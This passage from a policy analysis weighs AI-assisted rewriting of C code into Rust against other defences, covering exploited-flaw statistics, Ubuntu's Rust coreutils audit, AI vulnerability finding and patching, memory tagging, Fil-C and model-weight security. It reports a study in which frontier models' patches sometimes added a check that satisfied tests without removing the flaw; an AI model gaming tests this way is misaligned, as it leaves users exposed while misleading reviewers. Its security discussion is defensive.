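AI translation makes it easier to move a project out of a memory-safe language as well as into one. Mitchell Hashimoto, whom Willison quotes, concluded from the Bun rewrite that a project can move to almost any language in a week or two, and that Rust is now "expendable". ast-grep's developer lists the Roc language's move from Rust to Zig among the rewrites that inspired him.

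### What the cases have in common

Bun, curl and Tree-sitter all had large test suites that could run against a new version. Without those tests, the agents would have had no reliable sign of their mistakes, and Sumner could not have merged a million lines he hadn't fully read. The Pragmatic Engineer adds that a rewrite like Bun's needs a motivated engineer who knows the code very well and a willingness to spend money without knowing how well the rewrite will work. Sumner had written much of Bun himself, and his employer sells the model.

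All three programs are also open source, so their code was probably in the models' training data. That may have helped the agents guess what a confusing function was for, but it is hard to tell how much, because they could read the original code anyway. Anthropic's move of its Messages API to Rust suggests that agents don't need to have seen the code in training, since that code isn't public. In that case, though, the agents could compare their work with a service that was already running.

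The neglected libraries in Bradley and Sastry's plan have public code too, but many have few tests and no maintainer with time to supervise 64 agents. Arvinte and Cornelius showed that a model can write the missing tests for small libraries, but nobody has yet reported a rewrite as large as Bun's that started without good tests.

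## What could an attacker with a stolen model still exploit?

Most of the flaws that attackers are known to use would remain after a move to Rust. Memory-safety bugs make up roughly a fifth of the exploited vulnerabilities in a recent analysis, and the most common type, command injection, is not a memory-safety bug. Rewriting can also introduce flaws. When Ubuntu adopted Rust versions of its basic system tools, an audit found 113 problems in them, none of them memory-safety bugs. Moving to Rust would hurt attackers most in browsers, phones and operating systems, where memory-safety bugs often give them the most powerful access.

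### What attackers use now

CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* sorts 182 of them, from June 2024 to June 2025, by type of flaw. The table lists seven of the top ten types, with rankings from that report and counts from MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses*.

| Type of flaw | Number exploited | Rank among exploited flaws | Rank among all reported flaws |
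|---|---|---|---|
| Command injection | 20 | 1 | 9 |
| Use-after-free | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Out-of-bounds write | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Missing login check | 11 | 4 | 21 |
| Unsafe deserialization | 11 | 5 | 15 |
| Path traversal | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| Heap buffer overflow | 6 | 9 | 16 |

The three memory-safety types account for 32 of the 182, or about 18%. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because this total leaves out any memory-safety types below the top ten.

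That is far from the 70% at Microsoft and Chromium, partly because the catalogue covers many other kinds of product. *What Attackers Actually Exploited* (Sethuraman, 2026) counts 75 additions between April and June 2026, of which 15 concerned Microsoft and 7 Cisco. Many exploited products are web applications or devices with a web page for administrators, and their worst flaws are often errors in the software's logic.

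The catalogue is an imperfect guide to what a thief with a stolen model would do. MITRE warns that some kinds of attack are harder to detect than others, so the counts may miss them. The catalogue also reflects the habits of past attackers. Help Net Security's *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* reports that CISA's review of 2024 and 2025 found that most compromises came from opportunistic criminals scanning for known flaws. Someone with a capable model could look for unknown flaws instead. They would not have to rely on memory errors, because AI tools also find faulty decisions, as they have in curl.

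### What the compiler accepts

Command injection can happen when a program builds an operating system command from a user's text. The C function `system` makes this mistake easy because it passes a whole line of text to the shell, the program that interprets commands. Rust's usual equivalent, `Command`, takes the program's name and each argument separately and normally doesn't use a shell. An idiomatic rewrite can therefore remove some injection bugs as a side effect. But a translation that passes the same line of text to a shell keeps the bug and still compiles.

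Migrating a program to Rust is unlikely to fix a missing login check by accident. If an administrator's function in a C program doesn't check who is calling it, a faithful Rust version won't either, and the compiler can't flag the omission because it has no information about who should be allowed to do what. A faithful version also keeps path traversal flaws, in which a user-supplied file name leads outside the intended folder, and unsafe deserialization, in which a program rebuilds objects from data an attacker has chosen.

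An attacker can also get in without any flaw in the code, by using a stolen password or persuading an employee to help. Changing the programming language makes no difference to either. But Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, cited by Help Net Security, found that exploiting vulnerabilities had become the most common way for attackers to get into a network.

### Ubuntu's Rust tools

The best natural experiment comes from Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux. Linux systems depend on coreutils, a set of small commands for tasks such as copying, moving and deleting files and setting permissions. Ubuntu 25.10, released in October 2025, switched its default from the established GNU coreutils, written in C, to uutils, a Rust version that people wrote from scratch. The switch therefore provides evidence about Rust and rewriting, but only indirectly about AI translation.

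Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, hired the security firm Zellic to audit the tools after its own early review raised serious concerns. Ubuntu's *An update on rust-coreutils* reports that Zellic found 73 issues in the most security-sensitive tools and 40 in the rest. Of the 73, seven were critical, 11 high, 29 medium and 26 low, according to the summary quoted in Coopersmith's *Security audit of rust-coreutils* (2026).

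In April 2026 Canonical disclosed 44 CVEs in the tools, most of them from the audit. corrode's *Bugs Rust Won't Catch*, a post from a Rust training company, groups them by cause. These are the main kinds:

| Kind of flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| A file changes between a check and its use | `install` could be tricked into overwriting a system file |
| Permissions set too late | `mkdir` briefly left a private directory open to other users |
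| Wrong text encoding | `comm` replaced bytes that weren't valid text, which corrupted its output |
| Panic on unusual input | `sort` stopped when a file name wasn't valid text |
| Lost errors | `chmod` could report success after failing on most of its files |
| Different behaviour from GNU | `kill` could read a mistyped command as an order to end every process it could reach |

The `mkdir` flaw is a simple example of what the Rust compiler accepts. Slightly simplified, the code created a directory and then restricted it to its owner:

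```rust
fs::create_dir(&dir)?;
fs::set_permissions(&dir, Permissions::from_mode(0o700))?;
```

Both lines are safe Rust, but between them the directory has its default permissions. Another user who opens it then can keep it open after the second line runs. The fix is to set the permissions when creating the directory.

At least 11 of the 44 CVEs involve this kind of gap between two operations on the same file, judging by the descriptions reproduced in *uutils coreutils CVEs* (Funk, 2026). corrode thinks Rust makes some of these races easier to write than C does. C programmers commonly open a file once and keep using the open file, whereas Rust's most convenient functions look the file up by name each time, so an attacker may be able to put something else there between calls.

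An AI translator that aims for idiomatic Rust could easily make the same mistake. It might replace a sequence of C calls with two Rust functions and create a race that the C program didn't have. Ordinary tests would rarely reveal it, because both versions give the same result unless another program interferes at the wrong moment. Differential fuzzing is more likely to catch lost errors and corrupted output than races, because those bugs make the two versions behave visibly differently.

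corrode considers a flaw in `chroot` the worst of the 44. The command starts a program that can see only one part of the file system. The Rust version entered that part and then looked up the user's name, while it still had full administrator rights. The lookup goes through the C library, which may load more code from the disk, and an attacker could have planted that code. GNU's version looks up the name before it enters. Nothing in the Rust code itself looks wrong, since the danger comes from what a C library does when Rust calls it.

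### Was the switch a bad trade?

Zellic's audit found no buffer overflows, use-after-free bugs or other memory errors in the Rust tools, though corrode notes that this doesn't prove there are none. The post lists nine memory errors in GNU's C version from 2021 to 2026, including a heap overflow in `split`.

Comparing the handful of memory errors Ubuntu gave up with the 44 CVEs it got is too harsh on Rust, because GNU's developers have had 40 years to find their mistakes and Zellic did not examine the GNU tools with the same care. The security researcher lcamtuf adds that coreutils never had many memory-safety bugs. Races over files were always the greater danger, and the rewrite left out decades of lessons about them that the C code contained. A translator that worked from the C code would have had those lessons in front of it. In a video decoder or a browser, memory-safety bugs are the greater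 danger, so the result there could be very different.

Most of the flaws were also of limited use to an outsider. OSV's *GHSA-9gh9-hwpr-rvqq* (2026) rates one of the races 7.0 out of 10, which is high, but exploiting it requires access to the machine. Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-35362* (2026) rates another flaw 3.6, which is low. *uutils coreutils Vulnerabilities*, a page that tracks the project's vulnerabilities, puts the average at 5.1. It finds none of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, although 29 have public exploit code. An attacker who had already broken into a computer could use some of them to gain more control over it, but could seldom have used them to break in.

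Repairs took most of a year. Ubuntu 26.04, the long-term release of April 2026, still used GNU's versions of `cp`, `mv` and `rm` because of the races. On 1 May, Funk, who helps maintain GNU coreutils, found three of the disclosed flaws in a fully updated copy of that release, though he concedes that he may be overestimating the flaws' importance. The next version of the Rust tools fixed many of the remaining flaws. Holwerda (2026) relays in *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils* that the last three commands could then switch to Rust too. Ubuntu (2026) announced the full switch on 15 October. By then, users of Ubuntu 25.10 had been running Rust tools for a year, the first six months before Canonical disclosed the flaws.

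The two sets of tools still don't behave identically. uutils' *Rust Coreutils 0.9.0 Release* gives a pass rate of 91% on GNU's own tests, down from 95% in the previous version. The project attributes the drop to new and stricter GNU tests. Stenberg described the same problem for copies of curl, but here the test suite keeps changing as well as the code.

### Code from other people

An attacker can compromise a program through the packages it is built from, either by finding a flaw in one or by taking one over and adding malicious code. The latter is called a supply-chain attack. Safe Rust offers little protection against it, because malicious code can delete files or send them over the network without violating memory safety.

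Rust projects tend to use many small packages, so a rewrite can add more of them. One user commenting on Canonical's announcement found the source code of 409 outside packages bundled with Ubuntu's Rust coreutils. The user also noticed that the project changes its package list two or three times a day, often through an automated account. According to its report, Zellic did not evaluate how the tools are built and packaged.

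The user asked whether anyone had audited the 409 packages and did not get a clear answer. An Ubuntu developer replied that the company was adding a tool called cargo-auditable, which records in each compiled program the packages it contains. This helps owners quickly check whether a newly announced flaw affects them. The developer confirmed that the tool can't detect unannounced flaws. It also didn't yet work with coreutils.

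An attacker could use a stolen model to search all 409 packages for such a flaw, but a defender can use a model to do the same search before release. An owner who migrates with AI could also have the agents write small pieces of code instead of importing a package for each, but would then have to maintain that code.

Unsafe blocks and C libraries, such as Bun's Brotli decoder, need the same attention. For version 0.9.0, the uutils project removed dozens of unsafe blocks and moved many low-level calls to rustix, a package that offers them through a safe interface. Rustix still uses some unsafe code internally, but that code is in one place that many projects share and can check.

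### Crashes: the Cloudflare outage

Rust code often panics, or stops in a controlled way, when it encounters an error it cannot handle. On 18 November 2025, a panic took down a large part of Cloudflare's network, which carries traffic for many websites.

A change to a database's permissions caused Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 (Cloudflare, 2025). The change made a query return duplicate rows, and the results went into a file that Cloudflare's bot detector loads every few minutes. The detector had reserved space for 200 features (the traits it uses to recognise bots) and normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, so the loading code returned an error. The next piece of code called `unwrap`, a Rust function that takes the value out of a result and panics if there is an error instead. Visitors to many sites saw error pages for about three hours, and some services took until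 the evening to recover.

An older version of the same software received the same file and kept running, but it gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so websites that block bots turned away real people. It is hard to say which failure was better. The panic was far more visible, and at least it failed safely, because people trying to log in through Cloudflare's access service got an error page and none reached the application behind it.

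Less than three weeks later, the older software caused a shorter outage when code in the scripting language Lua tried to use an object that did not exist. According to Cloudflare (2025), the error did not occur in the Rust replacement, and a language with a strong type system prevents such mistakes. Rust seems to have prevented this kind of crash but not the kind that caused the earlier outage.

The November outage involved no attacker, but an attacker could use a stolen model to search a program's code for inputs that make it panic. A rewritten program may have many such inputs. Several commands in Intel's first translation of libgit2 panicked as soon as anyone ran them. A panic lets the attacker stop the program but not take it over, which for most owners is clearly better than a buffer overflow. The improvement matters less to a hospital or a power station, where stopping the system may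 be the attacker's goal. Owners can reduce the risk by having Clippy warn about every `unwrap` and replacing those calls with code that returns an error to the caller.

### Will attackers simply use other flaws?

Bradley and Sastry expect attackers to shift to other methods once memory-safety bugs become rare. How much that matters depends on how many usable flaws remain and how good the attacker's model is at finding them. Suppose that any one of a program's flaws would be enough to take it over, and that the model finds each with probability *q*, independently of the others. With *k* flaws left, the chance that it finds at least one is

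**1 − (1 − q)ᵏ**

For a program that starts with ten flaws, this gives:

| Flaws left | Weaker model (*q* = 30%) | Stronger model (*q* = 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (no rewrite) | 97% | over 99% |
| 8 (about curl's share removed) | 94% | over 99% |
| 3 (70% removed) | 66% | 94% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any program with several flaws left. Removing 70% of the flaws noticeably reduces the weaker model's chances but hardly affects the stronger one's. No model, however capable, can exploit a class of flaw that has been removed, but removing it protects the whole program less as models improve, unless very few other flaws remain.

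Supporters of migration can reply that some flaws are more useful to an attacker than others. A single memory-safety bug may let an attacker run code on a remote machine without a password, while a race in `mkdir` is useless to someone who doesn't already have access to the machine. If an attacker who can no longer use memory-safety bugs must exploit three other flaws in sequence, and only one flaw suits each step, even the stronger model succeeds only 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6).

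Android's record supports this reply, since memory-safety bugs made up a much larger share of its critical vulnerabilities than of all its vulnerabilities. CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws also supports it, since all three memory-safety types in the table rank higher there than among reported flaws. SecurityBrief quotes a comment on CISA's review that makes the same observation and names memory safety as one of the two leading categories behind compromises.

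But the other leading category is injection, which weakens the reply. Command injection ranked ninth among reported flaws but first among exploited ones, and missing login checks ranked 21st and fourth. Either can give a stranger control of a machine over the internet without a memory error or a chain of other flaws. Memory-safety bugs are powerful, but other flaws are just as useful to an attacker against the right target.

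The value of a rewrite depends heavily on what the software does. A browser, a video decoder or a phone's modem isn't meant to run commands from outsiders, so an attacker who wants to run code there usually needs a memory error. Removing those errors should make attacks much harder, even for someone with a stolen model. A router or an office server may have a web page that accepts commands from administrators. If that page has an injection flaw, rewriting the device's other code in Rust will barely slow the attacker down.

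CISA's review recommends eliminating the other common classes of weakness as well, and warns that many exploited vulnerabilities combine several. A migration is a good opportunity to look for them, since the agents have to read every function anyway. The owner should fix what the agents find as a separate step. If the translator adds a missing login check while changing the language, the old and new versions behave differently, and it becomes harder to tell the intended difference from a mistake.

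## Is migration cheaper than the other defences?

AI translation costs 2 to 31 cents per line of old code, and a large project would cost about $1 per line including human labour. Protecting model weights from the best state hackers would cost far more, perhaps tens of billions of dollars. But migration isn't always the cheapest way to stop memory-safety bugs. Owners who can accept slower software can recompile many C programs with full memory checks for almost nothing. AI-assisted patching covers every kind of flaw, but by November 2026 maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had reported to them.

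### The cost per line

The table divides the cost of each project by the number of lines in the original program.

| Project | Cost | Original lines | Cost per line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting by hand (industry estimate) | $1 trillion | 1 billion | $1,000 |
| The Great Refactor (budget) | $100 million | 100 million | $1 |
| Bun | $165,000 | 535,496 | $0.31 |
| Rust copy of curl | $8,600 | 185,000 | $0.05 |
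| libgit2, before repair | about $2,500 | 112,000 | $0.02 |

Wallach gives no source or breakdown for the first figure, and it looks high. If an engineer costs $300,000 a year, $1,000 per line means each engineer rewrites only 300 lines a year. Sumner estimated that rewriting Bun by hand would take three engineers a year, which comes to $900,000 at the same rate, or $1.68 per line.

Sumner's estimate is probably too low, because it would require each engineer to translate about 700 lines every working day. The industry figure may also include testing, certification and replacing systems in use. Depending on which estimate is closer, AI made Bun's rewrite between 5 and 3,000 times cheaper than manual work.

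### What the figures leave out

The Great Refactor's budget is the only one of the four AI figures that includes much human work. It comes to about $1 per line, of which about 70 cents is for staff and 5 cents is for AI services. Five cents per line would have just covered the Rust copy of curl, but at Bun's rate the AI bill for 100 million lines would be $31 million, about six times what IFP budgeted.

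The $165,000 figure for Bun covers only the model's work before the merge, at list prices. It excludes Sumner's time, the later security reviews and fuzzing, and fixing the regressions. The migration also didn't make all of Bun memory-safe, since C and C++ libraries and unsafe blocks remain.

For curl, the largest cost left out is upkeep. Converting every commit to the original project, at the roughly $20,000 a year estimated earlier, would add 11 cents per original line each year. That is more than twice the price of the translation, and after five years the total would be about 59 cents per line.

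The libgit2 figure is the cost of a program that compiled but mostly crashed. Arvinte and Cornelius report eight hours of repairs. At $100 an hour, those repairs would raise the total to 3 cents per line, and there would still be no evidence that most of the program works.

None of the AI figures includes certification, which makers of cars, aircraft and trains need before they can use new software. Wallach notes that several vendors already sell Rust tools qualified under ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, and that versions for aircraft, railways and spacecraft are planned. Qualified tools remove one obstacle, but the manufacturer must still certify the translated program.

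### Would the Great Refactor save $2 billion?

IFP estimates that securing 100 million lines would save about $2 billion. It assumes that an exploited incident costs $4.8 million on average, that fixing a vulnerability costs $3,000, that attackers exploit about 0.5% of vulnerabilities, and that 70% of vulnerabilities are memory-safety bugs. It doesn't give the number of vulnerabilities, but the other figures imply one:

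1. The expected cost of exploitation is 0.5% × $4.8 million = $24,000 per vulnerability.
2. Adding the cost of the fix gives $27,000.
3. A rewrite prevents only the memory-safety bugs, so it saves 70% of that on average, or $18,900 per vulnerability of any kind.
4. Dividing $2 billion by $18,900 gives about 106,000 vulnerabilities in 100 million lines, or 1.06 per thousand lines.

About 74,000 of these would be memory-safety bugs, and attackers would exploit about 370 of them. Nearly 90% of the savings come from preventing those 370 incidents.

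The implied density of 0.74 memory-safety bugs per thousand lines is plausible for code that attackers can reach. It is a little below Google's historical figure of about one per thousand lines for Android's C and C++. Heavy searching in 2026 alone found 81 vulnerabilities in curl, or 0.44 per thousand lines. Many libraries that handle no outside data probably have far fewer bugs per thousand lines.

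If memory-safety bugs make up 17.3% of vulnerabilities, as in curl, instead of 70%, the saving per vulnerability falls from $18,900 to $4,671. The next table shows the total for three densities.

| Vulnerabilities per thousand lines | Savings at 70% | Savings at 17.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.06 (implied by IFP) | $2.0 billion | $494 million |
| 0.5 | $945 million | $234 million |
| 0.1 | $189 million | $47 million |

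The project would cost $100 million, so it would pay for itself in every case except the last. At curl's share, it would break even at about 0.21 vulnerabilities per thousand lines.

Curl's share may be unusually low for open-source C. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the vulnerabilities that its models have found in open-source projects. Of the 95 CVEs it listed on 2 November, 65 were out-of-bounds accesses or use-after-free bugs, which is 68%, even though the list includes web applications in languages such as PHP. The sample isn't neutral, because Anthropic prioritised severe flaws and a model can often confirm a memory error simply by making the program crash. (One of the 65, in the network monitor Suricata, is a use-after-free in a Rust file.)

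IFP's estimate also assumes that every translation is perfect and every user is willing to install it, so the real savings would be lower. But $4.8 million looks like the cost to one victim, and a flaw in a popular library can affect thousands, so the savings could also be higher. IFP mentions WannaCry and Heartbleed, which each caused billions of dollars in damage, and preventing one such event would pay for the whole project many times over.

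The 0.5% exploitation rate fits recent experience. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic, of which attackers are known to have exploited two. But this reflects only attackers' past behaviour. If capable models raised the rate to 1%, the savings at a 70% share would be about $3.8 billion.

### Finding and patching bugs with AI

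Defenders can also use AI to find flaws in old code and fix them one at a time, instead of replacing the code. Anthropic has done this on a large scale since April under Project Glasswing, its program for giving selected defenders access to Mythos Preview. A model searches the code and lists possible vulnerabilities. Outside security firms reproduce each one, judge its severity and write a report. The maintainers then have to write and release a patch, and users have to install it.

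The dashboard shows how few findings had got through these steps by 2 November 2026:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Possible vulnerabilities found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reported findings directly to maintainers without outside review, some at the maintainers' request. Some of the 3,225 may be false alarms.

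Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports a lower count of fixes from VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, who counted 217 findings marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, the figure of 629 is higher because it includes every finding for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while 217 includes only the entries that the ledger labels "fixed".

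The larger figure is the better measure of how many vulnerabilities maintainers have fixed, but it is only 12% of the reported findings. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco found and fixed in their own products, so Glasswing has done more good than these figures show. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, as Cornelißen points out, which may explain some of its harsh tone.

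The gap between findings and fixes is growing, though. Between early September and early November, VulnCheck counted 11,813 new findings and only 15 more marked as fixed. The number marked as duplicates rose from 2 to 1,670. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find the same flaw. An attacker with a stolen model could find it too.

In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software*, Anthropic (2026) blames the delay on a shortage of people to validate findings. Better-prepared reports may help. Cornelißen runs a much smaller search that checks every finding and attaches reproducible evidence before a maintainer sees it. He reports that developers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

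AI can write the patches too, but not yet reliably for difficult flaws. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to fix six serious and complex vulnerabilities. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and didn't wrongly change the program's behaviour. Both models had low success rates. They often closed some vulnerable paths but left others open, or added a check that satisfied the tests without removing the cause.

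The test used only hard cases, and newer models may do better. But a rewrite has an advantage here, because the Rust compiler rejects many incomplete fixes for memory errors that a C compiler accepts.

By IFP's figures, patching 74,000 memory-safety bugs at $3,000 each would cost $222 million, or $2.22 per line, more than twice the Great Refactor's budget for rewriting the code. At curl's share, the same calculation gives only 55 cents per line, so patching would be cheaper. Neither figure includes the cost of finding the bugs, and patching doesn't prevent new ones.

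### Sandboxing

A sandbox runs a program, or part of one, with as few permissions as possible. If an attacker takes over a sandboxed image decoder, for example, the decoder still cannot open the user's files or send data over the network. The attacker needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox.

Sandboxing leaves the bug in place and limits what an attacker gains from it. Unlike Rust, it also helps against malicious packages and many logic errors. It works on ordinary computers today, and every major browser uses it. Wallach calls it useful but adds that Chrome still has security problems.

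The overhead depends on how often the sandboxed part exchanges data with the rest of the program. A separate process needs its own memory, and each message takes time. The delay is acceptable for decoding an occasional image but may be too long for a function that the program calls a million times a second. Developers must also divide the program into parts, which can be a lot of work in old code where everything shares the same data.

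Migration can recover some of this cost, as it did for Chromium's parsers.

### Memory tagging

Arm's Memory Tagging Extension keeps a four-bit tag for each 16-byte block of memory. When a program allocates memory, the allocator gives the blocks a tag and puts the same tag in spare bits of the pointer. The processor compares the two tags on every checked access and can stop the program if they differ.

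An overflow into a neighbouring object usually reaches blocks with a different tag. When the program frees an object, the allocator changes its tag, so an old pointer no longer matches.

Four bits allow only 16 tags. If the allocator picks them at random, a wrong pointer has a 1 in 16 chance of matching. An attacker who needs two independent matches succeeds on average once in 256 attempts, and a failed attempt normally crashes the program, which may alert the defender. Allocators can catch simple overflows more reliably by always giving neighbouring objects different tags.

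Tagging can also miss an overflow inside a single object. If Wallach's password program kept `buff` and `success` in one heap structure, they would have the same tag, and a long password would still overwrite `success`.

The tags need four bits for every 128 bits of memory, an overhead of about 3%. The slowdown depends on the chip and the settings. Google's Pixel phones gained Arm's version in 2023. According to Wallach, Apple's enhanced version ships in the iPhone 17 and M5 Macs and protects against attacks on speculation (work that a processor does in advance on a guess). Apple leaves it on permanently for the kernel and many system programs.

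For someone who already owns a device that supports memory tagging, using it is far cheaper than a rewrite. But tagging doesn't protect older computers that lack the hardware. Wallach asks what should happen to "all the legacy computers in the world", and factories or hospitals may keep theirs for decades.

### CHERI

CHERI (Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions) replaces ordinary pointers with capabilities. Each contains an address, the bounds of the memory it may access and a list of permissions. The processor checks every access against the bounds and permissions. It also keeps a hidden bit that marks the capability as genuine, and clears that bit if a program tampers with the capability, so an attacker cannot turn a plain number into a valid pointer.

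CHERI stops out-of-bounds accesses with certainty, whereas memory tagging can miss one if the tags happen to match. Stopping use-after-free bugs requires extra software that finds capabilities pointing to freed memory and disables them before the program reuses that memory. On a 64-bit machine, a capability takes 16 bytes instead of the 8 for an ordinary pointer, so programs with many pointers need noticeably more memory.

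Most C code needs only small changes to run on CHERI, but CHERI requires new processors. In 2026 these are mainly research boards and a few small embedded chips. A company choosing the chip for a new industrial controller might consider CHERI, but the owner of an existing server or phone cannot add it.

Wallach also argues that special hardware would still be useful if all software were memory-safe, because Rust doesn't prevent attacks such as Meltdown and Spectre. A processor may start reading past the end of an array before it has finished the bounds check. It later discards the result, but the read leaves traces that an attacker can measure. A Rust array's length is always known, so Wallach imagines an instruction that would pass the length to the processor with each read and prevent these out-of-bounds reads.

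### Recompiling old C with full checks

Fil-C is a C and C++ compiler that adds memory safety without changing the language. It keeps hidden information about the object each pointer belongs to and checks every access against that information. If a check fails, the program stops. A garbage collector manages freed memory, so an old pointer can never reach another object's data. Fil-C has no equivalent of Rust's unsafe block for ordinary code, so in this respect it covers more than a typical Rust translation.

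Compiling the existing C code with Fil-C also avoids the hardest problem in migration, showing that the new program behaves like the old one. The source code stays almost the same, the existing maintainers keep working on it, and their fixes need no conversion. Fil-C can already compile curl. Compiling curl this way should turn most of its 14 C mistakes of 2026 into crashes, without creating a separate copy that falls behind the original.

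Fil-C's main drawback is that it makes programs slower, usually by a factor of one and a half to four, according to its developer. Its garbage collector also needs extra memory, and the owner must recompile every library the program uses. Fil-C runs on Linux on ordinary PC processors, which excludes most phones and embedded devices.

Whether Fil-C is cheaper than migration depends on how much computing the program does. Suppose a company spends $5,000 a year on processor time for curl. If Fil-C doubled that, the extra $5,000 a year would be a quarter of what it might cost to keep the Rust copy up to date. For a video service that spends millions on decoding, even a 50% slowdown would soon cost more than a rewrite.

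Bounds-safety extensions cost less speed but more work. Apple developed one for the Clang compiler, called `-fbounds-safety`. The programmer adds the missing length to a function's declaration:

```c
void fill(char *__counted_by(len) buf, size_t len);
```

The compiler then adds a check wherever it cannot confirm that an access through `buf` stays within the `len` bytes it points to. Apple measured an average slowdown of about 5% in early tests on small benchmarks. Google reported in 2024 that bounds checks in the C++ standard library slowed its services by about 0.3%.

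These extensions don't stop use-after-free bugs, so they would not have prevented the four C mistakes on curl's September list. They are better suited to parsers, where overflows are more common. An AI agent could probably write most of the annotations. This is a much smaller job than translating the program, and a reviewer would have far fewer changes to read.

All these checks can also expose bugs that used to be harmless. In Wallach's password program, even the correct password overflows the buffer by one byte, so an exact bounds check would stop the program when a user typed it. Owners therefore need to test a recompiled program before relying on it, although they have much less to test than after a translation.

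| Defence | What it stops | Overhead | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted patching | any flaw that someone finds and fixes | none for users, but a lot of work for maintainers | now |
| Sandboxing | much of the damage after a break-in | extra memory and slower communication | now |
| Memory tagging | most overflows and use-after-free bugs | about 3% more memory for tags, some speed | recent phones and Macs |
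| CHERI | out-of-bounds accesses, and use-after-free with extra software | larger pointers | research boards and a few embedded chips |
| Fil-C | nearly all memory-safety bugs | typically 1.5 to 4 times slower | Linux on PC processors |
| Bounds-safety extensions | out-of-bounds accesses in annotated code | often 5% or less | now, for code that developers annotate |

### What would it cost to protect the weights?

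Better security might prevent a model from being stolen. RAND rates the security of model weights on a scale from level 1 to level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the highest level, SL5, as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hacking organisations. Such attackers have large budgets. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear program reportedly cost around a billion dollars, according to Brundage in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*.

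The only public cost estimate for SL5 seems to be a rough one from IFP, which writes in an essay on a national program to reach SL5 that building full-scale facilities would take "tens of billions in funding". Even $20 billion would be 200 times the cost of the Great Refactor.

That comparison overstates the cost of security, because the estimate covers whole data centres and AI companies are building data centres anyway. IFP doesn't separate out the extra cost of making them secure. Protection against less capable thieves would also be cheaper than SL5.

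Smaller facilities could come first. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could already build SL5 centres for running trained models, using proven technology. These centres would have limited outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. Such limits might suit a military service but would be awkward for a company with millions of customers. They also don't protect a model during training, when researchers need frequent access to it.

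Brundage rejects the view that security against states would slow AI research too much to be worth the effort. If security did slow research, the delay could cost a leading company more than the buildings would. Brundage still thinks protecting the weights is a good goal.

Migration could be part of that protection. IFP notes that leading AI companies may have up to billions of lines of code, and it wants DARPA to build on TRACTOR to harden that software. At the Great Refactor's $1 per line, rewriting a billion lines would cost $1 billion, which is a lot for a software project but a small part of a program costing tens of billions.

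### Which defences add up?

Two defences against the same bugs are largely substitutes. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, a perfect rewrite removes every memory-safety bug, and patching fixes half the flaws of each kind. The table shows how many flaws an attacker can no longer use to take over the program.

| Defence | 70 memory-safety bugs | 17 memory-safety bugs (like curl) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite in Rust | 70 | 17 |
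| Recompile with full checks | 70 | 17 |
| Both | 70 | 17 |
| Patch half of all flaws | 50 | 50 |
| Rewrite and patch | 85 | about 59 |

Rewriting a program that already runs with full checks adds little protection, though it may restore the speed lost to those checks. CHERI and memory tagging also overlap with a rewrite. They are still useful for a program only partly in Rust, because they can catch errors in the remaining C code and in unsafe blocks. Bun, with its large C and C++ libraries, would benefit from both.

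Patching and rewriting stop some of the same flaws, but not all. In the first column, patching stops 50 flaws without a rewrite but only 15 after one. For a program like curl, patching stops nearly as many flaws after a rewrite as before, because most of the flaws are unrelated to memory.

Sandboxing complements all of these defences because it limits the damage from any remaining flaws. Protecting model weights also complements them, because it makes a capable attacker less likely rather than making software harder to attack, but it doesn't help against attackers who use open-weight models.

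Patching and migration compete for the same people's time. Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects, many of which are already struggling to deal with them. The same maintainers would have to review a Rust translation and learn to maintain it. Memory tagging and recompiling require much less work from them, so a neglected library could use either one until somebody has time to check a rewrite.

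## What have governments asked for, and is rewritten code reaching critical systems?

Since 2023, the US government and its allies have asked software makers to publish plans for leaving C and C++. CISA and the FBI set a voluntary deadline of 1 January 2026, but nobody appears to have counted how many companies met it. The Linux, Android and Windows kernels now include some Rust but are still almost entirely C and C++. Two recent rewrites of old Linux components took more than two years to come into standard use. A rewrite could take well over a decade to reach most cars or factory controllers.

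### What a roadmap should contain

The first joint request came in December 2023 from CISA, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. They asked every software maker to publish a memory-safety roadmap. CISA's *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (2023) lists six elements:

- phases with dates and outcomes, such as a pilot project, a search for the most dangerous code, and rewriting
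- a date after which the company will write new code only in memory-safe languages
- a plan for training developers
- a plan for the C and C++ libraries that the product depends on
- regular public updates, perhaps every three or six months
- a promise to label each published vulnerability by type, so that outsiders can count the memory-safety bugs

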